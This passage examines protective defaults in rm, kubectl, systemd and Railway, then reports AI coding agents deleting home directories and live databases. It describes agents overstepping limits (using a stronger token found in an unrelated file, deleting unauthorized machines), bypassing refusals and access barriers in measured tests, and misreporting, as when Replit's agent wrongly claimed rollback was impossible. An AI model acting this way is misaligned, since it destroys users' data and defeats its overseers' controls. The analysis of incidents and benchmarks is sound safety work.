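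She now had to use `find`, which searches directories and can also delete what it finds. She noted that `find / -delete` seemed to have no protection, though she didn't intend to test it. Blocking a useful command can lead users to a tool with fewer safeguards, much as Chambers added `-f` when checks got in his way.

Walsh also reported the matter to GNU in *rm -fr . doesn't dir depth first deletion yet it is documented* (2012). Meyering answered that GNU's `rm` had rejected such requests for a long time and that POSIX required it to. Proulx tried a 2000 version of HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's Unix, and found that it refused `rm -rf .` too. GNU had refused names ending in `/.` since 1991, so it is unclear which system Walsh remembered. The root refusal of 2006 wasn't the cause, although her complaint about the lost command is still valid.

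Her idiom also wasn't quite as safe as she thought. If a script runs `rm -rf $dir/.` and `dir` is empty, the name becomes `/.`, which is the root directory. But the danger that justified the rule, that `rm -r .*` also matches the parent directory, has shrunk. Since version 5.2, released in 2022, Bash by default no longer includes `..` when it expands `.*`, so people who use recent versions still lose the idiom but get little protection in return.

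### Weaker copies and later repairs

No major version of `rm` seems to have gained a new kind of protection in 2025 or 2026. Developers have instead been repairing an existing one, the check against deleting the root directory, in uutils, a project that rewrites GNU's basic commands in Rust. Ubuntu 25.10 replaced many of the GNU commands with uutils versions, and the uutils `rm` had a weaker root check than GNU's.

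GNU's `rm` recognizes the root directory by its device and inode numbers, which together identify a directory whatever its name. It compares every directory it enters with those numbers. The Rust version checked the text of the path instead, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35349* (2026). If `/tmp/rootlink` was a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) to `/`, the check treated it as an ordinary directory because its path had more than one part, and `rm` could go on to delete the system. Losh had pointed out in 2004 that FreeBSD's text comparison would miss `//`, though he welcomed this as a way to bypass the check.

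Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35349* (2026) lists Ubuntu 25.10 as vulnerable and 26.04 as unaffected. Versions of uutils from 0.7.0 include the fix (MITRE's *uutils coreutils Path-Based Safety Bypass with --preserve-root* (2026)). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-35363 rust-coreutils* (2026) describes another way to bypass the same program's safeguards, caused by how it simplified paths. Version 0.9 improved its handling of `.` and `..` (Linuxiac's *Rust Coreutils 0.9 Released with Security and Performance Improvements*). Ubuntu 26.04 still uses GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, according to a participant in *An update on rust-coreutils*.

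A user who has heard that `rm -rf /` is now harmless may rely on the check, which has differed between machines. GNU has tightened its own version in small ways. In 2016 it stopped accepting abbreviations of `--no-preserve-root`, so anyone who wants to override the refusal has to type all eighteen characters.

### Compatibility as an argument

In July 2008, a user complained to GNU about another behavior of `rm` and asked how to get the standard changed. Blake (2008), in *bug with rm*, replied that the standard recorded more than thirty years of practice, and that it was too late to change what `rm` does without options, or with `-i`, because too many scripts relied on it. At most, the user could hope for a new option. The deadline for the standard's next edition had already passed, and even a successful proposal would take several years to reach all the current versions of `rm`.

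Compatibility is the strongest objection to most protective defaults, because the change hurts people who did nothing wrong and may not know that it happened. The person running a script often didn't write it and may be unable to repair it. The damage also depends on how the new default behaves. If `rm` starts refusing to delete files, the script gets a nonzero exit status, and a carefully written script stops where someone can see the problem. If `rm` starts prompting for confirmation, the script may hang waiting for an answer. If it silently skips files, they accumulate and slowly fill the disk.

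GNU had changed a default of `rm` two years before Blake wrote, and the objection was weak in that case. Hardly any working script could depend on `rm -rf /`, because running it on a real system would delete everything, including the script. The exceptions are scripts that clear a chroot from the inside or wipe a machine before disposal, and their authors can add one flag to keep the old behavior.

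Suppose that looking up and typing `--no-preserve-root` takes ten seconds, and that rebuilding a destroyed system takes one eight-hour day. Refusing to delete `/` without the flag then saves time overall if at least one attempt in 2,880 is an accident. Nobody has counted, but the true share may well be more than half. Accidents are a tiny share of deletions in general, which is why Mumaugh and Chambers get such a different result from a similar calculation for prompts on every `rm`.

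People seldom check the compatibility argument, and this weakens it. Nobody in these threads counted the scripts that would break, or named one. Such a count is possible. Schröder and Cito collected and sorted millions of aliases from public projects, and someone could search public scripts for a particular use of `rm` in the same way. Until someone does, people can object to any change by saying "scripts rely on it", and those deciding have to judge the objection by how plausible such a script is.

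### Firmware variables, 2016

Most modern PCs start with built-in software called UEFI, which keeps its settings in small variables on a chip. Linux presents these variables as files, so deleting a file erases the variable. Well-made machines recreate missing variables. In early 2016, Linux users reported that some laptops would not start after a deliberate `rm -rf --no-preserve-root /`, and reinstalling the system couldn't help because the damage wasn't on the disk.

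Users asked the developers of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, to make these files read-only. Lennart Poettering, its lead developer, answered that some tools need to write to them, and that an administrator can already ruin a system by overwriting the disk. Critics replied that a backup can restore an overwritten disk but can't fix a laptop that no longer starts. Matthew Garrett, who had written kernel code for these variables, thought people should blame him and the faulty firmware, not systemd.

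The user in this case had typed the override flag, so the refusal had worked as intended. But a user who types the flag is consenting to the loss of files, and nobody would guess from its name that this consent extends to the hardware. Prisma's old `--accept-data-loss` flag had the same defect.

One proposal was to stop `rm` from crossing into other file systems. GNU's `rm` has an option for this, `--one-file-system`, which would have protected the variables because Linux attaches them as a separate file system. josh (2016), in *Bricking systems using rm*, thought it probably should be the default, but warned that, unlike the refusal to delete `/`, it "might actually break real scripts in the wild". For example, a script that clears a folder containing another attached disk would leave that disk's files behind. Another reader suggested a one-letter version of the option, so that people would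 get used to typing `rm -rfo`.

Instead, the kernel developer Peter Jones had Linux mark most of these files as immutable, so that even an administrator can't delete one while the mark is in place. Tools that need to change a variable can remove the mark first. Because the protection is in the kernel rather than in `rm`, it also covers Python scripts and `find -delete`. It broke few programs because only a handful of specialized tools write to these files. Poettering's objection therefore ruled out making everything read-only, but not protecting the files in other ways.

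### An interactive `kubectl delete`

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of servers, called a cluster, and users control it with the `kubectl` command. `kubectl delete` acts immediately, and `kubectl delete namespace shop` removes everything under the name `shop`. People who manage several clusters can easily have the wrong one selected, so a correctly typed command can delete the live service instead of the test copy.

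In 2023, Kubernetes developers accepted a proposal for an `--interactive` (`-i`) flag that makes `kubectl delete` list what it will delete and ask for confirmation. Supporters argued that deletion is immediate and can't be undone. The developers left the default unchanged because many automated jobs run `kubectl delete` with nobody there to answer, and a prompt would make those jobs hang or fail. The flag became stable in version 1.30, in April 2024.

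The developers could have asked for confirmation only when a person was at a terminal, which would have spared most scripts, though not those that run with a terminal attached. Because the flag is optional, people who already worry about deletion will use it, while someone who is sure they have the right cluster selected will leave it out. A personal settings file added later, `kuberc`, lets each user turn confirmation on permanently. Unix users could do the same for `rm` with `alias rm='rm -i'`, which only a minority of the projects in Schröder and Cito's data used.

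### `systemd-tmpfiles --purge`

Version 256 of systemd, released in June 2024, added a `--purge` option to `systemd-tmpfiles`. Despite its name, this tool doesn't only manage temporary files. It reads configuration files that list the files and directories a system should have, and creates any that are missing. One of the configuration files that come with systemd lists `/home`, which holds users' personal files. The new option deleted whatever the configuration files listed, and a user who ran it without naming a particular one lost the contents of `/home`.

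When the loss was reported as a bug, the systemd developer Luca Boccassi answered that the manual described this behavior and that people shouldn't run commands they know nothing about. This is Gwyn's position on trusting the user, but it was a weak defense here because someone who reads "tmpfiles" and "purge" has good reason to expect to lose only temporary files. The tool also had a `--dry-run` option, but that helps only people who already suspect a problem.

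The developers changed `--purge` anyway. Since version 256.1, it has required the user to name at least one configuration file. They later added a mark for individual lines in those files, and the option now deletes only what a marked line covers, so it doesn't delete `/home` unless someone marks it. Deletion is therefore opt-in for both the file's author, who marks in advance what may be deleted, and the user, who chooses when to run the command.

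The change took days, while Sun's took years to enter the standard. Blake's objection didn't arise because the option was so new that hardly anyone could have written a script that relied on it.

### What decides such cases

| Proposed protection | Working scripts it would break | Worst loss it prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` refuses `/` | almost none | the whole system | default |
| `chmod -R` refuses `/` | probably few | a system that won't run | optional |
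| `rm` stays on one file system | some, never counted | other disks, firmware settings | optional |
| Linux locks firmware variables | a few specialized tools | the machine itself | default |
| `kubectl delete` asks first | many | a live service | optional |
| `--purge` needs a named file | almost none | everyone's personal files | default |

The severity of the possible damage can get a proposal considered, but it doesn't decide whether the default changes. Erasing a cluster can do far more harm than erasing a laptop, yet `kubectl delete` still doesn't ask for confirmation by default. In all three cases where the protection became the default, few working scripts relied on the old behavior. `chmod` is an exception, since probably few scripts run it on `/`, but the obstacle there was the written standard rather than existing scripts.

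Blocking a use of a command mattered less than the arguments about it suggest, provided the tool left a workaround. Losh could still clear his chroot with `rm -rf //`, and firmware tools could still unlock a variable. Only Walsh's complaint still seems justified, because no flag would restore `rm -rf dir/.`.

Protective defaults become harder to add as a tool ages, because people write scripts that depend on its original behavior. A designer can easily choose a cautious default in the week a command is released, but ten years later the same choice may be impossible, as the developers of `kubectl` found.

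By these tests, refusing to delete the user's own home directory looks like a good candidate, because the loss is severe and people rarely want it. The case is stronger now that AI agents have deleted home directories too. But the obvious check, comparing each name with the `HOME` variable, would break scripts, because test programs often point `HOME` at a temporary folder and delete it when they finish. `rm` could instead look up the home directory in the system's list of accounts, which those programs don't change. Administrators who remove old accounts would be unaffected, because the directories they delete belong to somebody else.

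## What accidental deletions by AI agents show

AI agents have emptied home directories and deleted live databases. If agents make these errors for the same reasons as people, the protections that programmers have argued about since 1981 should also work for agents. Three cases from December 2025 to July 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare.

### A stray `~/` in Claude Code

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported asking Claude Code to clean up an old repository, a folder that holds a project's files. The agent ran:

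```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names are folders in the project, and the fourth is the user's home directory. `rm` deleted all four. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, lists documents, application settings and the Mac's password store among the losses. Claude Code could no longer log in, because its credentials were deleted too. Nobody could recover the files, because the solid-state drive had already cleared the space they occupied.

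The evidence is one user's post and a log that Claude examined afterwards. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, quotes Claude's conclusion that the agent had "accidentally included" the home directory, but this doesn't explain why the error happened.

Another report suggests how LovesWorkin's deletion may have happened. In November 2025, according to Docker, Claude Code created a directory named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. Because the tilde wasn't in quotation marks, the command deleted the home directory instead. The novice in the *Handbook* who typed `rm *` to remove a file named `*` made the same mistake. If LovesWorkin's repository also held a directory named `~`, a listing could show it as `~/`, next to `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`, and an agent that copied the names would produce LovesWorkin's command. Docker doesn't mention such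 a directory in LovesWorkin's case, so this is only a guess.

The defaults in `rm` and Claude Code didn't stop the command. `rm` refuses to delete the root directory but not a home directory. Claude Code asked for permission before most commands, so the user either approved this one or had turned the prompts off. Docker assumes the prompts were off but gives no evidence.

Leaving permission prompts on doesn't always prevent accidental deletions. In October 2025 Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had deleted every file he owned on an Ubuntu system, although he had not switched off permission checks. The log included failed attempts by `rm` to delete `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`. GNU's `rm` would have refused a plain `/`, so the command probably contained a pattern such as `/*`. The prompt would not have shown what that pattern expanded to.

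### A temporary home directory in Codex

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, reported that Codex had deleted almost all the files on his Mac during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a second agent that was reviewing the work misread the variable `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Shumer stopped the process before it could delete the remaining files.

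OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of similar reports. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, said the model had tried to point the `HOME` variable at a temporary folder, as test programs often do, and had then deleted the real home directory instead (quoted in Willison, 2026).

His statement doesn't give the commands. Here is one way it could happen:

```
HOME=/tmp/test ./run-tests
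rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The assignment applies only to `run-tests`, so `rm` deletes the real home directory instead of `/tmp/test`. Mark ran into the same rule when he left out a semicolon on Ubuntu.

Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, which would have blocked the deletion. Sottiaux said the problem arose most often when users had chosen "full access" mode, with neither the sandbox nor automatic review of risky actions. A single setting had therefore removed the default protection for the whole session. OpenAI accepted that the deletions should not happen even in that mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

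This account is better supported than the one from December, because the user and the company agree that Codex deleted files and that `$HOME` was involved. But the claim that such deletions are "extremely rare" rests on OpenAI alone, and the explanation doesn't fit every report:

- Bruno Lemos lost a live database after Sol ran what it called "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*.
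- Joey Kudish said that the model had finished his task correctly before it began deleting files, as eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports.
- In September, a contributor to the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* described a Mac whose Documents folder had emptied on the day a friend installed Codex. The sandbox was on, and the log contained no command that deleted the folder, so the agent may not have been responsible.

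OpenAI promised to change the model's standing instructions, steer users towards safer modes and add safeguards to Codex, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). In August, the Daily News summary *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* listed mitigations including stricter checks on deletion commands, an instruction not to reuse system variables, and further safety training.

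### PocketOS and the two ways to delete a volume

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud-hosting company. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running a Claude model, was working on the company's staging (test) system when a credential failed. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, write that the agent then found a more powerful token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway this instruction:

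```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

A volume is a virtual disk, and this one held the live database. Railway deleted it at once.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything, then restored the data, apparently in full. The customer and Railway agree about the deletion, but accounts of the backups differ. Kaya and colleagues write that the agent deleted the backups stored on the volume and that Railway used its own copies. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

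Railway already had an undo, but it covered only one route to the same deletion.

| Route | Intended operator | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| dashboard, a web page with buttons | a person | undo for 48 hours | undo for 48 hours |
| API, an interface for programs | a script | immediate and permanent | undo for 48 hours |

Railway's dashboard followed Norman's principles, while its API followed Gwyn's. Abdelwahab explains that automated jobs relied on the API to carry out any request with a valid token. The AI agent was working for a person but used the API built for scripts, so the protections Railway had designed for people did not apply.

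The request would also have got past most of the protections that designers have proposed for agents. A confirmation prompt in the dashboard would never have appeared. Removing a dangerous command from Railway's command-line tool, as Prisma did with its own, would not have helped, because the agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests. If Cursor had asked the user to approve the command, the user would have seen an ID with no indication of which database it belonged to.

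A narrower token would have stopped the request. Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and the easiest path gave the most access. A narrower token also protects data only if the agent can't access a stronger one.

Railway instead put the undo on its own servers, so it works whichever program sends the request. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that the API would keep deleted volumes for 48 hours. Scripts can still delete volumes without responding to a prompt, and only the few that need a volume's space or name back immediately might break. Delayed deletion is therefore much easier to add to an established system than a prompt or a refusal, which is why Railway could make the change within a week.

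The undo helps only if somebody notices the loss within 48 hours, which is likely for a live database but much less likely for an archive. It covers only the deletion of volumes, so it can't reverse a `DROP TABLE` that an agent sends to a database on one. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's newer interface because it offers a fixed set of tools.

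Kaya and colleagues describe two similar recoveries. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy` with an out-of-date state file and deleted a database along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal snapshot. In all three cases, the data survived because the agent couldn't reach the last copy.

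Keeping deleted files for a time can also save personal files. In early 2026 an agent called Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while organizing a desktop. According to Docker, it used terminal commands, which bypass the Mac's Trash. The owner recovered the photographs because Apple's iCloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

### Slips and mistakes by agents

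An agent's intention is harder to establish than a person's, because the evidence is usually the agent's later explanation of its own log. Still, the commands fit Norman's distinction fairly well.

| Case | What the agent was apparently trying to do | What went wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, December 2025 | delete three folders | the command named a fourth | slip |
| Claude Code, directory named `~` | delete that directory | the shell expanded its name | slip |
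| Codex, July 2026 | delete a temporary folder | `$HOME` still held the real path | slip |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | fix a problem in the test system | it chose to delete a volume, and the volume was live | mistake |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, virtual machines | delete three machines named by the user | it chose three others | mistake |

The Codex case resembles what Norman calls a mode error, since the deletion would have been right if `HOME` had held the temporary path. The last case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing. When Sol couldn't find the three machines the user had authorized it to delete, it substituted three others without asking, stopped their running programs and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some uncommitted work might be gone.

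A preview should help more with the slips. An agent that planned to delete a temporary folder and saw "this will delete `/Users/mattsdevbox`" could notice the mismatch. A preview of the PocketOS deletion would have matched the agent's plan, so it would have helped only if it had also included a fact the agent had wrong, for example that the volume belonged to the live system and that customers had written to it a minute earlier.

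People's slips and agents' slips can look alike without having the same cause. Norman's explanation, that practiced actions need no attention, doesn't obviously apply to a language model. But Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model found a somewhat similar effect. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, strengthening internal patterns associated with feeling relaxed made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while strengthening patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. This resembles Stephenson's claim that fear of the drill made him careful. The finding covers only one model and comes from secondhand notes, and it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

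### Railway's comparison with people

Railway argued in its changelog that people would have behaved differently, because a human "hesitates before a bad command" while an agent moves on to the next tool. Abdelwahab adds that a person knows production and staging mean different things, and stops and asks for help after making a mistake.

These claims can be checked against a post on Railway's own support forum, *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). On 13 April 2026, less than two weeks before Railway restored the PocketOS data, a customer reported deleting a live database through the same API call. Two volumes attached to the same place had stopped the database from starting, and the customer deleted the wrong one while trying to clear the fault. The post is in the first person and doesn't mention an agent.

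The error is close to the PocketOS agent's, since both operators deleted a volume to get past an unrelated fault. The customer did stop and ask for help, as Abdelwahab says people do. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Asking for help did no good because the API had no undo. Railway added one after an agent's deletion became famous, although this customer had already lost a database because of the same gap.

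One post shows that people make this error but not how often. Railway's claim that agents keep going when they should stop has better support. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 108 long computer tasks each. When the agents got stuck, they tended to look for workarounds instead of asking the user, and in about a third of the tasks they bypassed the interface visible to the user.

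The tendency also varies between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after an agent has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in 19%. In a second test, which began just after an automatic reviewer had refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them. Railway's description therefore fits Sol much better than Astra.

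### Measured rates of destructive actions

Model developers and researchers have tested how often agents destroy things they shouldn't. The rates they found range from zero to more than half of runs, mainly because their tests measured different things under different conditions.

OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6 put the user's changes into a project and checked whether the model could finish a coding task without overwriting them. Astra's test used simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. OpenAI ran this test with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction on when to stop and get the user's approval.

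| OpenAI's measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids overwriting the user's work (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.83 | – |
| avoids overwriting it and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| destructive actions in office tasks, no confirmation policy | – | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| destructive actions in office tasks, with the policy | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor on the first measure. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but had tried to train the caution into GPT-5.6 instead. After the July deletions, it went back to adding instructions. Astra looks much better. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks.

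A model that scores 0.0% could still sometimes destroy something. If a tester sees no failures in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The zeros in the last row may also understate the risk, because the policy makes the agent ask the user before acting, and the earlier approval figures suggest that users would often say yes.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, says that Sol had been much worse in this area than Anthropic's models. It also objects to both companies drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from counts on everyday tasks. That objection is weaker for deletion, because deletion is itself an everyday task.

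Independent researchers mostly report higher rates because they build tasks that tempt an agent to go too far. Kaya and colleagues cite the SABER benchmark, in which every model took harmful actions at a rate above 54%, with little difference between small and large models. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) used harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its permission. In one example, three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file when asked to tidy up. Claude Code exceeded its permission in 17.1% of scenarios, but in none when the prompt included a statement of what the user had consented to.

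That difference suggests that many of these errors are mistakes about what the user wants, since a clearer statement of permission wouldn't stop a slip such as an unquoted `~`. Users can reduce the risk of such mistakes by stating what an agent may delete, although the agent still has to follow the instruction.

Each benchmark's definition of a failure affects what it can detect:

- *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) separates deleting the wrong object from using a broader command than the job needs. An agent that deletes the right branch of a project with too powerful a command commits only the second error. The benchmark also records when an agent asks a useful question instead of acting.
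- *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares a repository's files before and after a run and marks the run if any file has disappeared without a request. This counts one lost file the same as a thousand, and a deleted home directory wouldn't register at all if the repository survived.
- *InfraBench* (2026) found three destructive file operations in the logs of 515 runs on server-maintenance tasks. In one, an agent wiped a database server to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. Three is a minimum, because the reviewers kept no complete record of the actions they had cleared.
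- In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), 51.3% of the harms involved deleting, wiping or truncating data. The researchers had selected these cases because they were harmful, so the figure shows how common deletion is among harms but not how often agents cause harm.

Kaya and colleagues also tested how much the damage depends on the database. They gave six small open models ordinary requests, such as cleaning up a test area, in a synthetic shop that ran on nine database systems. With standard settings, the share of runs that permanently lost protected data ranged from 0% (0 of 432) on Apache Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The share varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%.

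Cassandra did well because it saves a snapshot by default before anyone empties or drops a table. Railway added the same protection to its API. In a separate scripted test of 22 typical errors, run without a model, the minimum backup setup in each vendor's documentation undid every loss of protected data on four systems.

These percentages exaggerate the loss of original data. In more than half of the runs with losses, the agent had deleted only a backup copy of one table, which was a natural step in one of the tasks. The researchers also cleared MySQL's change log before each run, and on a real server that log might have made it possible to recover more data. The models were much smaller than Sol or Astra, so the results are better evidence about databases than about current agents.

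The study also reproduced PocketOS's other problem. Researchers left a powerful credential in a table. One model saw the credential in 70 runs and used it in 20 of them, mostly to make a change that its own account couldn't make. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore works only if the agent can't find a credential with broader ones.

### Incident reports have no denominator

The incidents don't show how often agents delete things by accident, because nobody has published how many sessions could have led to a deletion. Losing five home directories in ten thousand sessions would be a serious problem, but losing five in a billion would make agents safer than most people. OpenAI presumably knows how many sessions ran in full-access mode in July, but it called the deletions "extremely rare" without giving a figure. Reports also overrepresent spectacular losses and well-known users, and people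 seldom post about files they deleted themselves.

Reports can still show a pattern if the share of people exposed to a risk is roughly known. Vaughan wrote in July that every reported Codex deletion had happened without the sandbox. Suppose a quarter of Codex sessions ran without it, which is Anthropic's figure for Claude Code sessions that skip permission checks. If the sandbox made no difference, the chance that three independent reports all came from that quarter would be 1 in 64. This is moderate evidence that the sandbox helps, though the September report from the Mac user weakens the pattern if Codex was responsible.

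Records of people's accidental deletions also don't show how many commands those people ran in total. The tests above compare models only with one another. A fair comparison with people would require giving experienced programmers the same ambiguous cleanup requests and counting what they delete.

### Fewer errors per command can mean more losses

Even a measured error rate wouldn't settle how much an agent's user stands to lose. The expected number of permanent losses in a year is

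*losses = n × p × q*

where *n* is the number of commands, *p* is the chance that a command deletes something it shouldn't, and *q* is the share of those deletions that nobody can undo. Suppose that a person types 100 commands on each of 250 working days and that one command in 50,000 is a harmful deletion. An agent makes ten times fewer errors per command but runs 2,000 commands a day. These figures are invented.

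| Operator | Commands a year | Harmful deletions per command | Share that nobody can undo | Permanent losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 25,000 | 1 in 50,000 | all | 0.5 |
| agent | 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | all | 1 |
| agent with half the error rate | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | all | 0.5 |
| agent whose deletions can usually be undone | 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

The agent is ten times more reliable than the person but loses twice as much, because it runs twenty times as many commands. Halving its error rate, roughly the improvement that OpenAI reports in serious flags from Sol to Astra, would bring its losses level with the person's. If the user then doubled the agent's workload, it would again lose twice as much. An undo that covers nine deletions in ten reduces losses by the same factor however many commands the agent runs.

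Comparing by work done instead of by year changes the result. Agents tend to take more steps than people, so suppose that this one needs four commands where a person needs one. Its 500,000 commands then do five years of a person's work, during which the person would have lost data two or three times. The agent is safer per task. But the user has only one home directory, and the agent does five years' worth of work there in one year. An employer who compares costs per project and a user who wants to keep family photographs can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same error rate.

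A new model can also change the error rate for every user at once. People's slips are mostly independent, whereas every user of Sol had the same model, and several lost files within days of its release. A shared fault is easier to fix, because one change by OpenAI reaches everyone, but a user's experience with one model becomes a poor guide to the next. Somebody who had run GPT-5.5 without the sandbox for months and lost nothing had little reason to expect the same from Sol.
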